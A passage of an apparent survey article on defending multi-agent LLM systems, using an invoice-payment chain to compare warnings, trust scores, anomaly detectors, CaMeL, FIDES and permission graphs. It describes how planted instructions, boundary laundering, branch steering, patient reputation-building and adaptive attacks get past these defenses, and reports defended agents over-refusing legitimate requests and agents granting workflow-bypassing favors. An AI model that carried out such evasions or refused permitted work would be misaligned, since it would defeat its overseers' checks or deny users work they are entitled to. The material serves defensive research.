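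The researchers tried two kinds of defense. One added a general safety warning to every agent's standing instructions. The other, which they call a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having safely handled an unrelated harmful request. Each defense had a passive version, in which the agent only refused, and an active version, in which it also worked to stop the instruction from spreading. The team ran 36 simulations for each defense on each of five GPT models.

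The researchers measured cooperation by taking agents from ordinary simulations, with their message histories, and giving them unusual but harmless requests. The table shows averages across the models.

| Defense | Simulations without the harmful outcome | Harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive false memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
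| Active false memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The warnings improved security by about 11 percentage points but reduced cooperation by 26 to 35 points. A payer with the passive warning might refuse almost half of the finance director's odd but legitimate requests, such as paying a supplier early. Cooperation fell most in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which followed 91.7% of the harmless requests without a defense and 16.7% with the active warning. The false memories did not measurably reduce cooperation on average, so the "tax" in the title applies to the warnings, not to every defense. The memories may have avoided this loss because a concrete example shows an agent which requests to refuse more clearly than general advice to be suspicious does, but the study did not test this explanation.

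The averages also hide differences between models. The passive false memory made no difference for GPT-4o mini, which avoided the harmful outcome in 50.0% of simulations with or without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse with either warning, though 36 simulations are too few to rule out chance.

This is early evidence. The models are old, the study covers one scenario, and the 12 attacks were simple and did not adapt to the defenses. Peigné and colleagues also acknowledge that following odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together.

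Agents should sometimes refuse requests from other agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found that agents often do one another favors that bypass the intended workflow, even though each action is individually permitted. For example, if the reader asks the payer to release a payment while the checker is busy, and the payer agrees, the payment goes out unchecked. Rules that confined agents to their own tasks worked better than rules that only redirected requests. Penalties for harm and feedback about consequences reduced harmful favors without ending cooperation. A good measure of cooperation should therefore count refusals of legitimate requests separately from refusals of improper ones.

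### What security costs newer models

*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, tested two defenses on GPT-5.4. In one, a quarantined model reads outside material and passes summaries to a second model, which acts on them. No attack succeeded with this defense, but only about 3% succeeded without it. The defense also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 90.5% to 80.8%. In a separate test on software problems, it reduced the share solved by 9.2 percentage points because the summaries left out information that the acting model needed.

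The other defense was a monitoring model that blocked whatever it scored as too suspicious. At one setting, it wrongly blocked at least one step in 14 of 50 ordinary software tasks, but the agents completed all 50 by trying other approaches. A paying agent whose genuine approval was blocked would have no other approach to try, and a safe system should not give it one. Even with the monitor, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 stayed close to the original 3%.

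Some defenses interfere far more with harmless tasks. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) cites a study in which defended models failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the undefended model. The defended models had not yet seen any tool output, so they were reacting to the task itself and not to planted text. When the surrounding software retried a refused step, the same words triggered another refusal, and the share of tasks that ran out of time rose from 13% to as much as 99%. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* attributes these failures to models responding to how text looks instead of to who has authority and where the text came from. Role confusion has the same basic cause.

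### A trust score from the model's attention

A separate program can screen messages without making the agents more suspicious. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) score each message by the attention pattern it produces in a language model. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the one the model is processing. A model has many attention heads, each of which weights the earlier tokens differently. Llama-3.1-8B, the model the researchers mainly used, has 32 layers with 32 heads in each.

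Under the A-Trust method, a message can be untrustworthy in six ways: it can be false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The method learns from more than 20,000 example messages, each with exactly one of these faults or none, and scores a new message in four steps.

1. Llama reads the message along with the receiving agent's role, its task and the earlier messages. For each head *h* in each layer *l*, the program records the attention weight α that the last token gives to each of the message's *n* tokens. It combines them using a geometric mean:

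   Attn<sup>*l*,*h*</sup> = (α<sub>1</sub> × α<sub>2</sub> × … × α<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

2. The program averages the results for each head across the layers, which reduces the message to 32 numbers.
3. Six simple classifiers, one for each fault, turn those numbers into six probabilities.
4. If any probability exceeds the threshold for that fault, the program withholds the message. For factual accuracy there are two thresholds, and a model with access to Google Search checks messages that fall between them.

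A-Trust caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages in tests of four kinds of attack on systems that answered questions or wrote programs. GPT-4o caught 50% to 68% when asked to rate the messages directly, and took 11.7 seconds per message compared with 0.4 for A-Trust. A-Trust also worked when the agents ran on GPT-4o and Llama only scored the messages, so it could protect agents that run on a closed model.

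A-Trust's effect on the final result depended on the attack. On physics questions in a fully connected network, one attack that altered messages made the system refuse to answer 94.6% of the time, which fell to 23.5% with A-Trust. Another attack, which gave an agent a malicious role, raised the share of wrong answers from 39.6% to 68.3%, and A-Trust lowered it to 47.9%.

A-Trust also flagged 6.7% to 9.6% of messages in attack-free runs, counting only questions the system answered correctly. He and colleagues report that the defense reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than two percentage points, but their results show a 4.1-point drop on programming tasks.

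A false alarm rate of 7% is high when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 messages are malicious. A filter that catches 85% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 7% of honest ones would stop eight or nine of the 10, along with about 700 honest messages. Only about one in 80 flagged messages would be malicious, and employees who had to review them all might soon approve them without looking.

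The method is also weakest at judging factual accuracy, which matters most to the invoice chain. With a single threshold, its classifier for factual accuracy wrongly flagged 33% of acceptable messages, which is why the researchers added the web search. But a web search is unlikely to reveal which bank account belongs to a supplier. A forged invoice can also pass the other five tests, because it can be relevant, logical, unbiased, clear and well written.

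He and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about A-Trust. They argue that such attackers would need the trust scores to refine their messages and would not have access to them. This argument is weak because the researchers have released their code and data and the scoring model is open, so an attacker could build a close copy and practice on it. Nobody has shown that this would work.

### Why a good record can mislead

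A receiver can also judge a message by its sender's past conduct. A common way to turn a record into a score uses the beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a probability:

expected reliability = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of favorable and unfavorable reports. The formula treats every agent as if it started with one of each, so a new agent scores 1/2. An agent with 18 good reports and 2 bad ones scores 19/22, or about 0.86. That is slightly below its raw success rate of 0.90, because 20 reports are limited evidence. As reports accumulate, the score moves closer to the raw rate.

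The formula works well when past and future jobs are alike and the agent's failures are accidental, but an attacker can choose when to fail. Suppose a dishonest checker correctly handles 998 invoices for $20 each. Its score is 999/1,000, or 0.999. It then approves a $48,000 payment to a thief. After somebody reports the theft, its score is still 999/1,001, or about 0.998, well above that of the honest agent with two mistakes. The theft counts as only one bad report in 999, although the loss is more than twice the total value of the other 998 invoices.

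By the same formula, the publisher of postmark-mcp, with its 15 clean versions, would have scored 16/17, or about 0.94, just before the harmful release. Giving more weight to recent reports would not have helped, because those were good too. Weighting each report by the money at stake would make the deception harder, since an agent would have to handle large payments honestly before anyone trusted it with another. An attacker who expects a large enough theft could still find it worthwhile to wait.

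An agent can also discard a bad record by returning under a new name. With 2 good reports and 18 bad ones, it scores 3/22, or about 0.14. Under a new name, it scores 0.5 again. Any agent with more bad reports than good ones gains by starting over. A company could give newcomers a lower starting score, but this would also penalize every honest newcomer. Otherwise, it needs a way to link the new name to the old owner, and it cannot calculate that link from the reports.

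The reports may also be wrong. If nobody notices that a payment went to a thief, the checker gets another good report for approving it.

He and colleagues tested a simpler kind of record alongside A-Trust. Their system removed an agent if the filter had flagged more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. It removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but these attackers misbehaved persistently. An agent that attacked in one query out of 20 would raise its rate of flagged messages by only about five percentage points and stay far below the limit. The researchers discuss agents that behave well at first, but they did not test any.

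### Comparing agents that do the same job

When several agents work on the same question, a system can compare their answers without knowing the agents' histories. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, propose a rule called SecMAS for choosing one answer. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the rule measures how similar each pair of answers is. If there are *m* agents and at most *f* are malicious, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 answers most similar to it. The system uses the answer with the highest score.

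The researchers tested groups of 10 agents with two malicious members, so each score used the six closest answers. Across 500 tasks, attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against other rules for combining answers and almost never against SecMAS. This held even when the attackers knew the rule, the honest agents' answers and the model that managed the system. Without an attack, SecMAS performed about as well as the other rules.

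Few defenses have passed such a demanding test, but SecMAS needs several agents for every part of the job, and most of them must be both honest and right. If 10 reader agents open the same forged invoice, all 10 may report the thief's account number. The rule also compares messages by general meaning, so two approvals that differ only in the account number might count as almost identical, and it could easily select the wrong one. Ordinary code that compares the number with the one on file would be more exact and need less computation.

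### Looking for a compromised agent in the network

Other detectors use records of who said what to whom. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the system as a graph, with agents as points and the messages between them as lines. After every round of conversation, a graph neural network combines each agent's words with those of its neighbors and estimates the probability that the agent is compromised. G-Safeguard then blocks outgoing messages from the agents it flags. In a chain of GPT-4o mini agents, this reduced the success rate of attacks through tools from 36.5% to 3.0%, and of prompt injection on one set of questions from 45.9% to 27.5%.

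G-Safeguard learns from labeled examples of attacks, which a company may not have. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector only on normal conversations. It creates artificial anomalies by distorting the numerical representations of some agents' messages, then teaches the detector to separate these from the rest. In use, the detector flags the agents that least resemble the others.

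The two detectors have different strengths. Researchers often measure detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen compromised agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50%. G-Safeguard scored between 94% and 100% on the kinds of attack it had trained on. When Miao and colleagues trained it on prompt injection and tested it on poisoned memories, it scored 60% to 64%, compared with 73% to 79% for BlindGuard.

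Miao and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to make their messages resemble honest ones. BlindGuard still scored 76% to 84%, and the attacks succeeded about as often as ordinary ones. The researchers call this a simple adaptive attack, so a more determined attacker might do better. Their main tests also made detection easier, because exactly three agents were compromised and BlindGuard always flagged the three most suspicious. A real company would not know how many agents were compromised, though a version that used a fixed threshold gave similar results in a smaller test.

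BlindGuard hardly changed the accuracy of answers when there was no attack. It may still have flagged honest agents often, because a group that answers one question together can lose a member and still get it right. In the failures the researchers examined, it flagged honest agents that reasoned in an unusual format and missed malicious ones that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats.

Later tests in *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used attacks that imitated normal messages more closely, and false alarms were much more common. The table shows the share of honest agents each detector wrongly flagged across five sets of tasks. AcMAS is the researchers' own detector.

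| Detector | Agents take turns in fixed rounds | Agents act at their own pace |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 20–26% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 30–35% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | 4–6% | 5–7% |

Researchers may unintentionally favor their own method when they test it against rivals, and the results for the two older detectors varied widely between runs. The second column is still a serious concern, because both detectors assume fixed rounds and many real agents start work whenever a task arrives.

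AcMAS examines each agent's hidden states rather than its messages. It averages the hidden states from normal work and flags an agent whose current state points in a sufficiently different direction. It then shifts that agent's hidden state back toward the average and has the agent answer again, instead of cutting it off. In a team of five specialists, isolating the agents flagged by G-Safeguard reduced the share of tasks that produced a final answer, correct or not, from 96% to 68%. With AcMAS, the share stayed at 96%, and attacks succeeded 5% of the time.

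AcMAS works only with models whose hidden states are accessible, and Xu and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to it for future research. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) did test attackers who knew how its detector worked, coordinated with one another, and mixed right answers with wrong ones. The detector, which looks for agents whose scores differ from the majority's, still identified malicious agents in 81% to 82% of cases on average.

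Coordinated attackers are a particular problem for any method that treats the majority as normal. *GroupGuard* (2026) notes that most earlier studies looked at individual malicious agents and overlooked organized groups. Miao and colleagues did test one form of collusion, in which a compromised agent behaved oddly to draw attention away from the others. When the agents were arranged in a chain, BlindGuard reduced this attack's success rate from 31.8% to 19.3%.

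A detector that summarizes a whole message can also miss a small change. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that the malicious part may be only a few tokens in an otherwise normal response, so its detector examines individual tokens as well as whole messages. *SentinelAgent* (2025) instead uses a language model to watch agents, the links between them and whole paths through the network. This could reveal a suspicious sequence of steps that each look harmless, but the watching model also has to read text that an attacker may have written.

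Most of these detectors suit groups whose members do similar work, because an unusual agent stands out. In the invoice chain, each agent has a different job, so their messages normally differ. If a detector wrongly isolates the checker, no other agent can take its place, and the company must either stop paying its suppliers or pay invoices that haven't been checked.

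## Can permissions contain an agent that has been deceived?

Warnings, filters and detectors are meant to keep an agent from believing a false message. Permissions restrict the agent to actions it has been granted, even if it believes the message. If the payer can send money only to accounts already on file, a forged invoice can fool all three agents in the chain without any money reaching the thief.

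Permissions can contain a deceived agent only if something other than the model enforces them. A policy check does this with code outside the model that allows or refuses each action. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) judges such checks by an old test from the security researcher James Anderson, which requires whatever guards a resource to check every access, resist tampering and be simple enough to verify. A rule in the model's instructions fails all three requirements, since a model can read a rule and not follow it. Code outside the model can meet them, although in the paper's experiments deployed external checks still fell short in two ways.

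### Joining a name to a right

Most computer systems keep the name of a resource separate from the right to use it. When a program supplies a file name, the operating system checks whether that program may use the file. The name can come from anyone, but the program acts on it with its own full authority. In Hardy's story of the confused deputy, the customer supplied only a file name, and the compiler used its own permission to write to that file.

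In 1966, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described an alternative in which each running computation had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it. The operating system kept the list, so a program could not forge an entry. Hardy's remedy depends on capabilities both identifying an object and granting permission to use it. The compiler would use the customer's capability for the output file instead of its own permission, so it wouldn't have to work out whose authority applies.

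The payer agent normally has a general right to send money and takes the account number from a message. Under a capability design, it would instead hold one capability per approved supplier, issued by the finance department's software and valid only for payments to the account on file, up to a set amount. A fraudster could still put any account number in an invoice, but that would not give the agent a capability to pay that account.

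This protection depends on how well the company issues and selects capabilities. A deceived checker could still pick the capability for the wrong supplier. Somebody also has to issue a new capability when a supplier signs up or changes banks, and a fraudster would probably target that step.

### A plan that the invoice cannot change

The best-known design of this kind for language models is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it. Suppose the finance director asks a system protected by CaMeL to pay a supplier's latest invoice if it matches an open order.

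1. A privileged model reads the director's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but never the invoice. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the invoice, extract the supplier and amount, find the order, compare the amounts, look up the account on file, and pay.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes every tool call.
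3. When the plan needs a detail from the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value in a fixed form, such as a name or a sum.
4. The interpreter attaches two facts to each value: where it came from and who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit these facts.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and the facts attached to them, then allows or denies the call.

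An instruction in the invoice to pay a second account has no effect on this plan. The privileged model never receives it, and the quarantined model that processes it cannot call a tool. At most, the instruction can make the quarantined model return a false value.

A false value can be enough for a thief, which is why CaMeL needs the last two steps. Suppose the privileged model had written a plan that takes the account number from the invoice instead of the company's records. Every step would run in the intended order and the money would go to the wrong account. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that prevents this, written in a logic for describing everything a program might do:

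AG(*pay* ⇒ ¬(*recipient tainted* ∨ *amount tainted*))

AG means "at every point of every possible run", and "tainted" means derived from untrusted data. The system may pay only if neither the recipient nor the amount was derived from untrusted data. The amount on an invoice is untrusted, so the plan would have to use the amount on the order. If the supplier had legitimately added a delivery charge, the system would refuse to pay it or have to ask a person.

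CaMeL uses the term "capabilities" for the facts attached to each value. A capability in the older, 1966 sense gives the program holding it a right, whereas CaMeL's policy function uses the attached facts as evidence to grant or refuse the right. Both designs avoid the confused deputy's mistake of checking only which program is making the request.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control uses similar evidence in a more systematic way. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent at Microsoft called FIDES, in which every piece of data has one label for integrity and another for confidentiality. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the new label combines the old ones:

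label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, only readers on both inputs' lists may read the result. If finance and a steel supplier may read an order, and finance and the purchasing department may read a price comparison, only finance may read a summary of the two.

FIDES applies two basic rules to these labels. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision and all its inputs are trusted. It may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The second rule limits what an attacker can learn, but it does not stop planted text from influencing the agent.

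Applied simply, such labels would soon leave an agent unable to act. Once the model has read one untrusted invoice, everything it writes afterward is untrusted, so it can no longer pay anyone. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables. The model sees only a variable's name and can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time, so the model can read a variable's contents when it has to, but doing so restricts what it may do next.

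FIDES can also ask a quarantined model a question about a variable and limit the form of the answer. A yes or no carries only one bit of information, so a policy might allow it where it would reject free text. That exception needs care, because one false "yes" to "Does this invoice match the order?" is enough to release a payment.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. FIDES stopped every attack when its policies were on. Without policies, every design they tried, including FIDES, failed to stop some attacks, so hiding data in variables was not enough by itself. FIDES with policies on also completed 8% more tasks than a simple labeled agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1.

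FIDES's guarantee covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. For instance, a supplier that receives an early payment may learn that a confidential test came out in its favor. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that this kind of guarantee is weakest in programs where data can easily become instructions, as it can in an agent.

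### What happens to the labels at a handoff

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a group of agents is not safe even if each of them runs CaMeL.

One experimental system had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running GPT-5.2 under CaMeL. A user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans. The orchestrator then put the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

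Untrusted data can become a trusted instruction just by crossing from one agent to another, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any system has this problem if its agents can call one another and at least one tool returns untrusted data. In such a system, some request will let that data shape another agent's plan, though the proof does not show that such requests are common.

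The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction whose text depends on a tool's output, and each variable carries a record of where its value came from. For example, an orchestrator could tell the payer to send the sum in one variable to the account in another, and the payer's privileged model would write its plan without seeing either value. The table shows attack success rates on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Each entry covers 949 attacked tasks.

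| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Individual protection accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and boundary laundering explains every attack that still succeeded. The results for the last two models also show the benchmark's limits. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so its row cannot show whether CaMeL helps. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) similarly found that all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's messaging tasks failed even with the policies off. It also reports that an automated attacker built by OpenAI consistently got past GPT-5.5's defenses. The argument for using CaMeL with newer models therefore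 depends more on its design than on its benchmark scores.

The proof that multi-CaMeL is safe assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency between values, but the current interpreter misses some, such as a value that depends on which branch of the plan did not run. The proof also covers only trees in which each agent has one parent, which excludes the many agents that talk as equals or share a memory. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any policies on data, so the results show only that planted text failed to add steps to a plan.

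Other designs try to record what led to an action across a less orderly group of agents. *SafeFlow* (2026) builds a graph of the tasks, messages and tool calls that untrusted text has influenced. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lets a rule refer to every message, approval and exchange between agents that led to an action. With such a record, a company could refuse any payment unless the receiving account had first been compared with the one on file.

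### Restricting which agent may act next

The hijacking attack that Triedman and colleagues demonstrated changes which agent acts next, so another defense is to fix the permitted order in advance. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking*, a 2026 conference paper by Jha and colleagues, presents such a defense and shows that checks that rely on a model's judgment can fail.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, called ControlValve. Before work begins, a model that has seen only trusted information draws a graph of which agent may call which, and writes a rule for each connection. During the work, ordinary code checks every call against the graph. If the graph permits the call, a second model judges whether it obeys the rule for that connection.

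For the invoice chain, the graph would connect the reader to the checker and the checker to the payer. The code would refuse a direct call from the reader to the payer, whatever reason the reader gave. A rule on the connection from the checker to the payer might also require every approval to cite an open order. A similar graph would have blocked the attack on ServiceNow, in which a ticket-sorting agent enlisted a more powerful one, provided that the graph's author had not connected those two agents.

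ControlValve's rule check still depends on a model's judgment, the weakness that its designers identified, though its graph check does not. Villa and colleagues also warn that the first model may write rules that are too loose, which would leave a gap in protection for the rest of the task.

A developer can avoid that risk by defining the graph by hand. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) says that several popular frameworks, including LangGraph and Microsoft's Agent Framework, let developers set in advance the connections between agents and the points where a person must approve. Because the graph is in the source code, other software can extract it and look for dangerous paths before anyone runs the system. A fixed graph suits routine jobs like paying invoices better than open-ended research, where nobody knows beforehand which agent will be needed.

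CaMeLoT applies the same idea to the order of steps within a plan. CaMeL checks one call at a time and has no natural way to express a rule about the whole job. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of its possible runs and searches for a run that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends the privileged model a description of the failure and asks for a better plan. A company could write, for example:

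AG(*pay* ⇒ *checker has run*)

Nikolaou and colleagues tested this with a plan for a computer security team and seven unsafe variants, such as one that disconnected a machine without approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven before any tool ran, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the comparison shows a difference in scope, not quality. CaMeLoT cannot replace CaMeL's checks, because some security policies depend on facts unknown until the plan runs. It could fully reproduce 22 of 28 policies.

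Rules about order can confirm that the checker ran before the payer, but not that the checker judged the invoice correctly.

### When the checker itself is compromised

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the checker's judgment fails completely. Its system closely resembles the invoice chain. A supervisor written in ordinary code passes each task to a researcher, a validator and an executor in a fixed order. The researcher gathers information, the validator approves or rejects the task, and the executor changes a database of 1,000 real email records from the energy company Enron.

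The researchers placed two protections in front of the executor. One required a signed token that could be used only once and only for the task in question. The other was a policy check that separately determined whether the action was permitted, without reading the retrieved documents. The researchers ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times under each main condition.

They tried two attacks. In the first, which they call memory poisoning, they replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything and could sign tokens. In the second, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a forged approval, and the validator had to judge the task from that agent's summary.

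| Attack and protection | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks wrongly blocked | Unsafe tasks the validator let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator replaced, no protection | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Validator replaced, token and policy check | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged approval, no protection | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Forged approval, token and policy check | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |
| Forged approval, token, policy check and filter | 0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

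In the first two rows, the protections contained the validator without repairing it. It still approved every unsafe task, but none of its approvals led to an unsafe action. The 100% in the last column follows from the design of the attack, since the substitute routine never reviewed anything.

Safin and colleagues then tested each protection separately against an attacker who held the signing key. The token alone gave no protection, because the attacker could sign a valid one. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe action. A signature is still useful against an attacker without the key, but the study did not test that case. The researchers ran this comparison only once, on 60 tasks per condition.

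The forged approval never got an unsafe task approved, even without protection, because it made the validator suspicious. But the validator then rejected about half of the legitimate tasks as well, which would serve an attacker who wanted to stop a company from paying its suppliers. The token and the policy check could not prevent these rejections, since they can only refuse what the validator has approved. The drop from 59.3% to 49.1% was probably chance.

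Adding a filter between the researcher and the validator reduced wrongly blocked tasks from 49.1% to 7.4%. The filter is another call to the same model, with instructions to remove claims that someone has already approved or verified the task. It leaves the rest of the text alone and doesn't judge whether the task is safe. With the obvious forgery removed, the validator also approved three unsafe tasks out of 72, but the policy check stopped all three.

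The filter will probably do less well in practice, where a subtler forgery might get past it. The forged approvals were blatant, and in a separate test the filter distinguished all 60 tampered cases from all 60 clean ones with complete confidence. The rate of wrongly blocked tasks is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval was 28% to 70% before the filter was added.

A larger concern is that the main version of the policy used the same labels that the researchers used to score the results, so it could hardly fail. They repeated the attacks with a separate list of permitted actions and resources, and again no unsafe action went through. But they had written both the list and the tasks, and the list agreed with their labels in all 60 cases. The experiment therefore shows that code can enforce a correct policy after a model has failed, but not whether a company would write a correct one.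 It also covers only one model, a version of Gemma 4, and 13 types of action.

In this study, the action and the resource were enough to identify every unsafe task. Invoice fraud is harder to recognize, because a payment to a thief uses the same tool and the same kind of request as a payment to a supplier. A policy that merely permits the payer to send money would allow both, so the policy also has to compare the receiving account with the supplier's account on file.

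### What the restrictions cost

Strict permissions also stop legitimate work, and estimates of how much vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same 97 tasks, none of which contained an attack, with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 and blocked 26. Among the 16 banking tasks, it completed six and blocked eight.

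Fewer completed tasks are lost with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Most failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. For example, a plan written to look up one order cannot add another search if the invoice turns out to cover two.

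A fixed plan can also continue when it should stop. In several of these tasks, a subagent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates instead. The parent's program had no step to detect this, so it used the wrong data.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) proposes letting a planner revise part of its plan after seeing outside data, while code checks that the revision uses only tools on the original list. This restores some flexibility, but an attacker could still influence how the agent uses those tools.

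The approach is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because the planner cannot know in advance what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a branch for each situation it could foresee, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. CaMeL also uses more computation. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defense, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

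In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept that such defenses can cut task completion by up to 30%, but argue that this comparison is unfair because it ignores human oversight. If a company let an unprotected agent send money, it would have a person approve each payment. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent could finish without asking anyone. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%. FIDES, which needed approval only when an action broke a rule, finished 50.1%. A new version called Prudentia, which tells the planner about the rules so that it can plan around them, finished 59.1%.

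Fewer requests for approval may also mean fewer careless approvals, but the study did not measure this. It assumed that a person would approve the legitimate requests and stop the malicious ones.

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. For an email with ten tasks, this replaces ten questions with one, but a single careless answer could then allow all ten actions.

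### Who writes the rules?

A policy check enforces its policy even when that policy is bad. Villa and colleagues consider handwritten policies error-prone even when developers have software to help find mistakes. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect large organizations with hundreds of tools to accumulate duplicate and inconsistent rules.

Having a model write the policy saves work but brings back some of the original problem. In Conseca, one model writes a policy for each task and ordinary code enforces it. Villa and colleagues argue that a deceived planning agent could predict the policy and propose a series of steps that each look harmless. CaMeLoT limits the model's role further, letting it only suggest rules from a short list of types, such as "this step must come before that one". Ordinary code turns each suggestion into a formal rule and rejects any that mentions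 an unknown tool. This prevents malformed rules, but the model may still leave out a rule the company needed.

The invoice chain is easy to constrain because a few rules cover most of the danger: pay only accounts on file, only for amounts on open orders, and ask a person about any change of account. An agent that answers customers' emails is much harder to constrain. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) notes that simple enforcement can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved party, but not from telling an approved party too much.

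### Harm within the permission

A fixed plan still contains choices, and untrusted data can influence them. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A plan for browsing the web might include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice and the agent clicked on it. The agent was still following its plan, but the attacker had chosen which branch it took. Similarly, if the payment plan has one branch for invoices that match an order and another for those that don't, a forged invoice only needs to appear to match an order for the agent to take the first branch.

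Another layer of enforcement, such as a filter on web traffic, can reduce the damage. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tested such a filter on an agent instructed to obey whatever appeared on the screen. The filter blocked all 21 unauthorized requests, which had all gone through without it, and the corresponding legitimate requests still worked. But it checked only whether the task permitted the destination, so it would not stop a harmful request to a permitted site.

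Permissions also depend on trusted records being correct. If a fraudster persuades an employee to change a supplier's bank details, the fraudster's account becomes the one on file. CaMeL and FIDES would then label the new account number as trusted because it came from the company's own records, and the paying agent would be acting within its permissions. A dishonest supplier wouldn't need to change any records to get paid for goods that never arrived, if the invoice matched a real order. No label on the data would reveal either fraud. A cap on each payment would limit the loss, and a waiting period after any change of account would give someone time to phone the supplier.

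## How is authority passed along a chain of agents?

The easiest way to give a subagent the authority it needs is to hand over the user's own credential. Suppose the finance director logs in to the company's payment service and the agent software copies the director's access token to every agent. An access token is a string of characters that a program presents to a service instead of a password, and is unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads. Sharing the director's token would get the invoice chain working immediately, but it would be dangerous.

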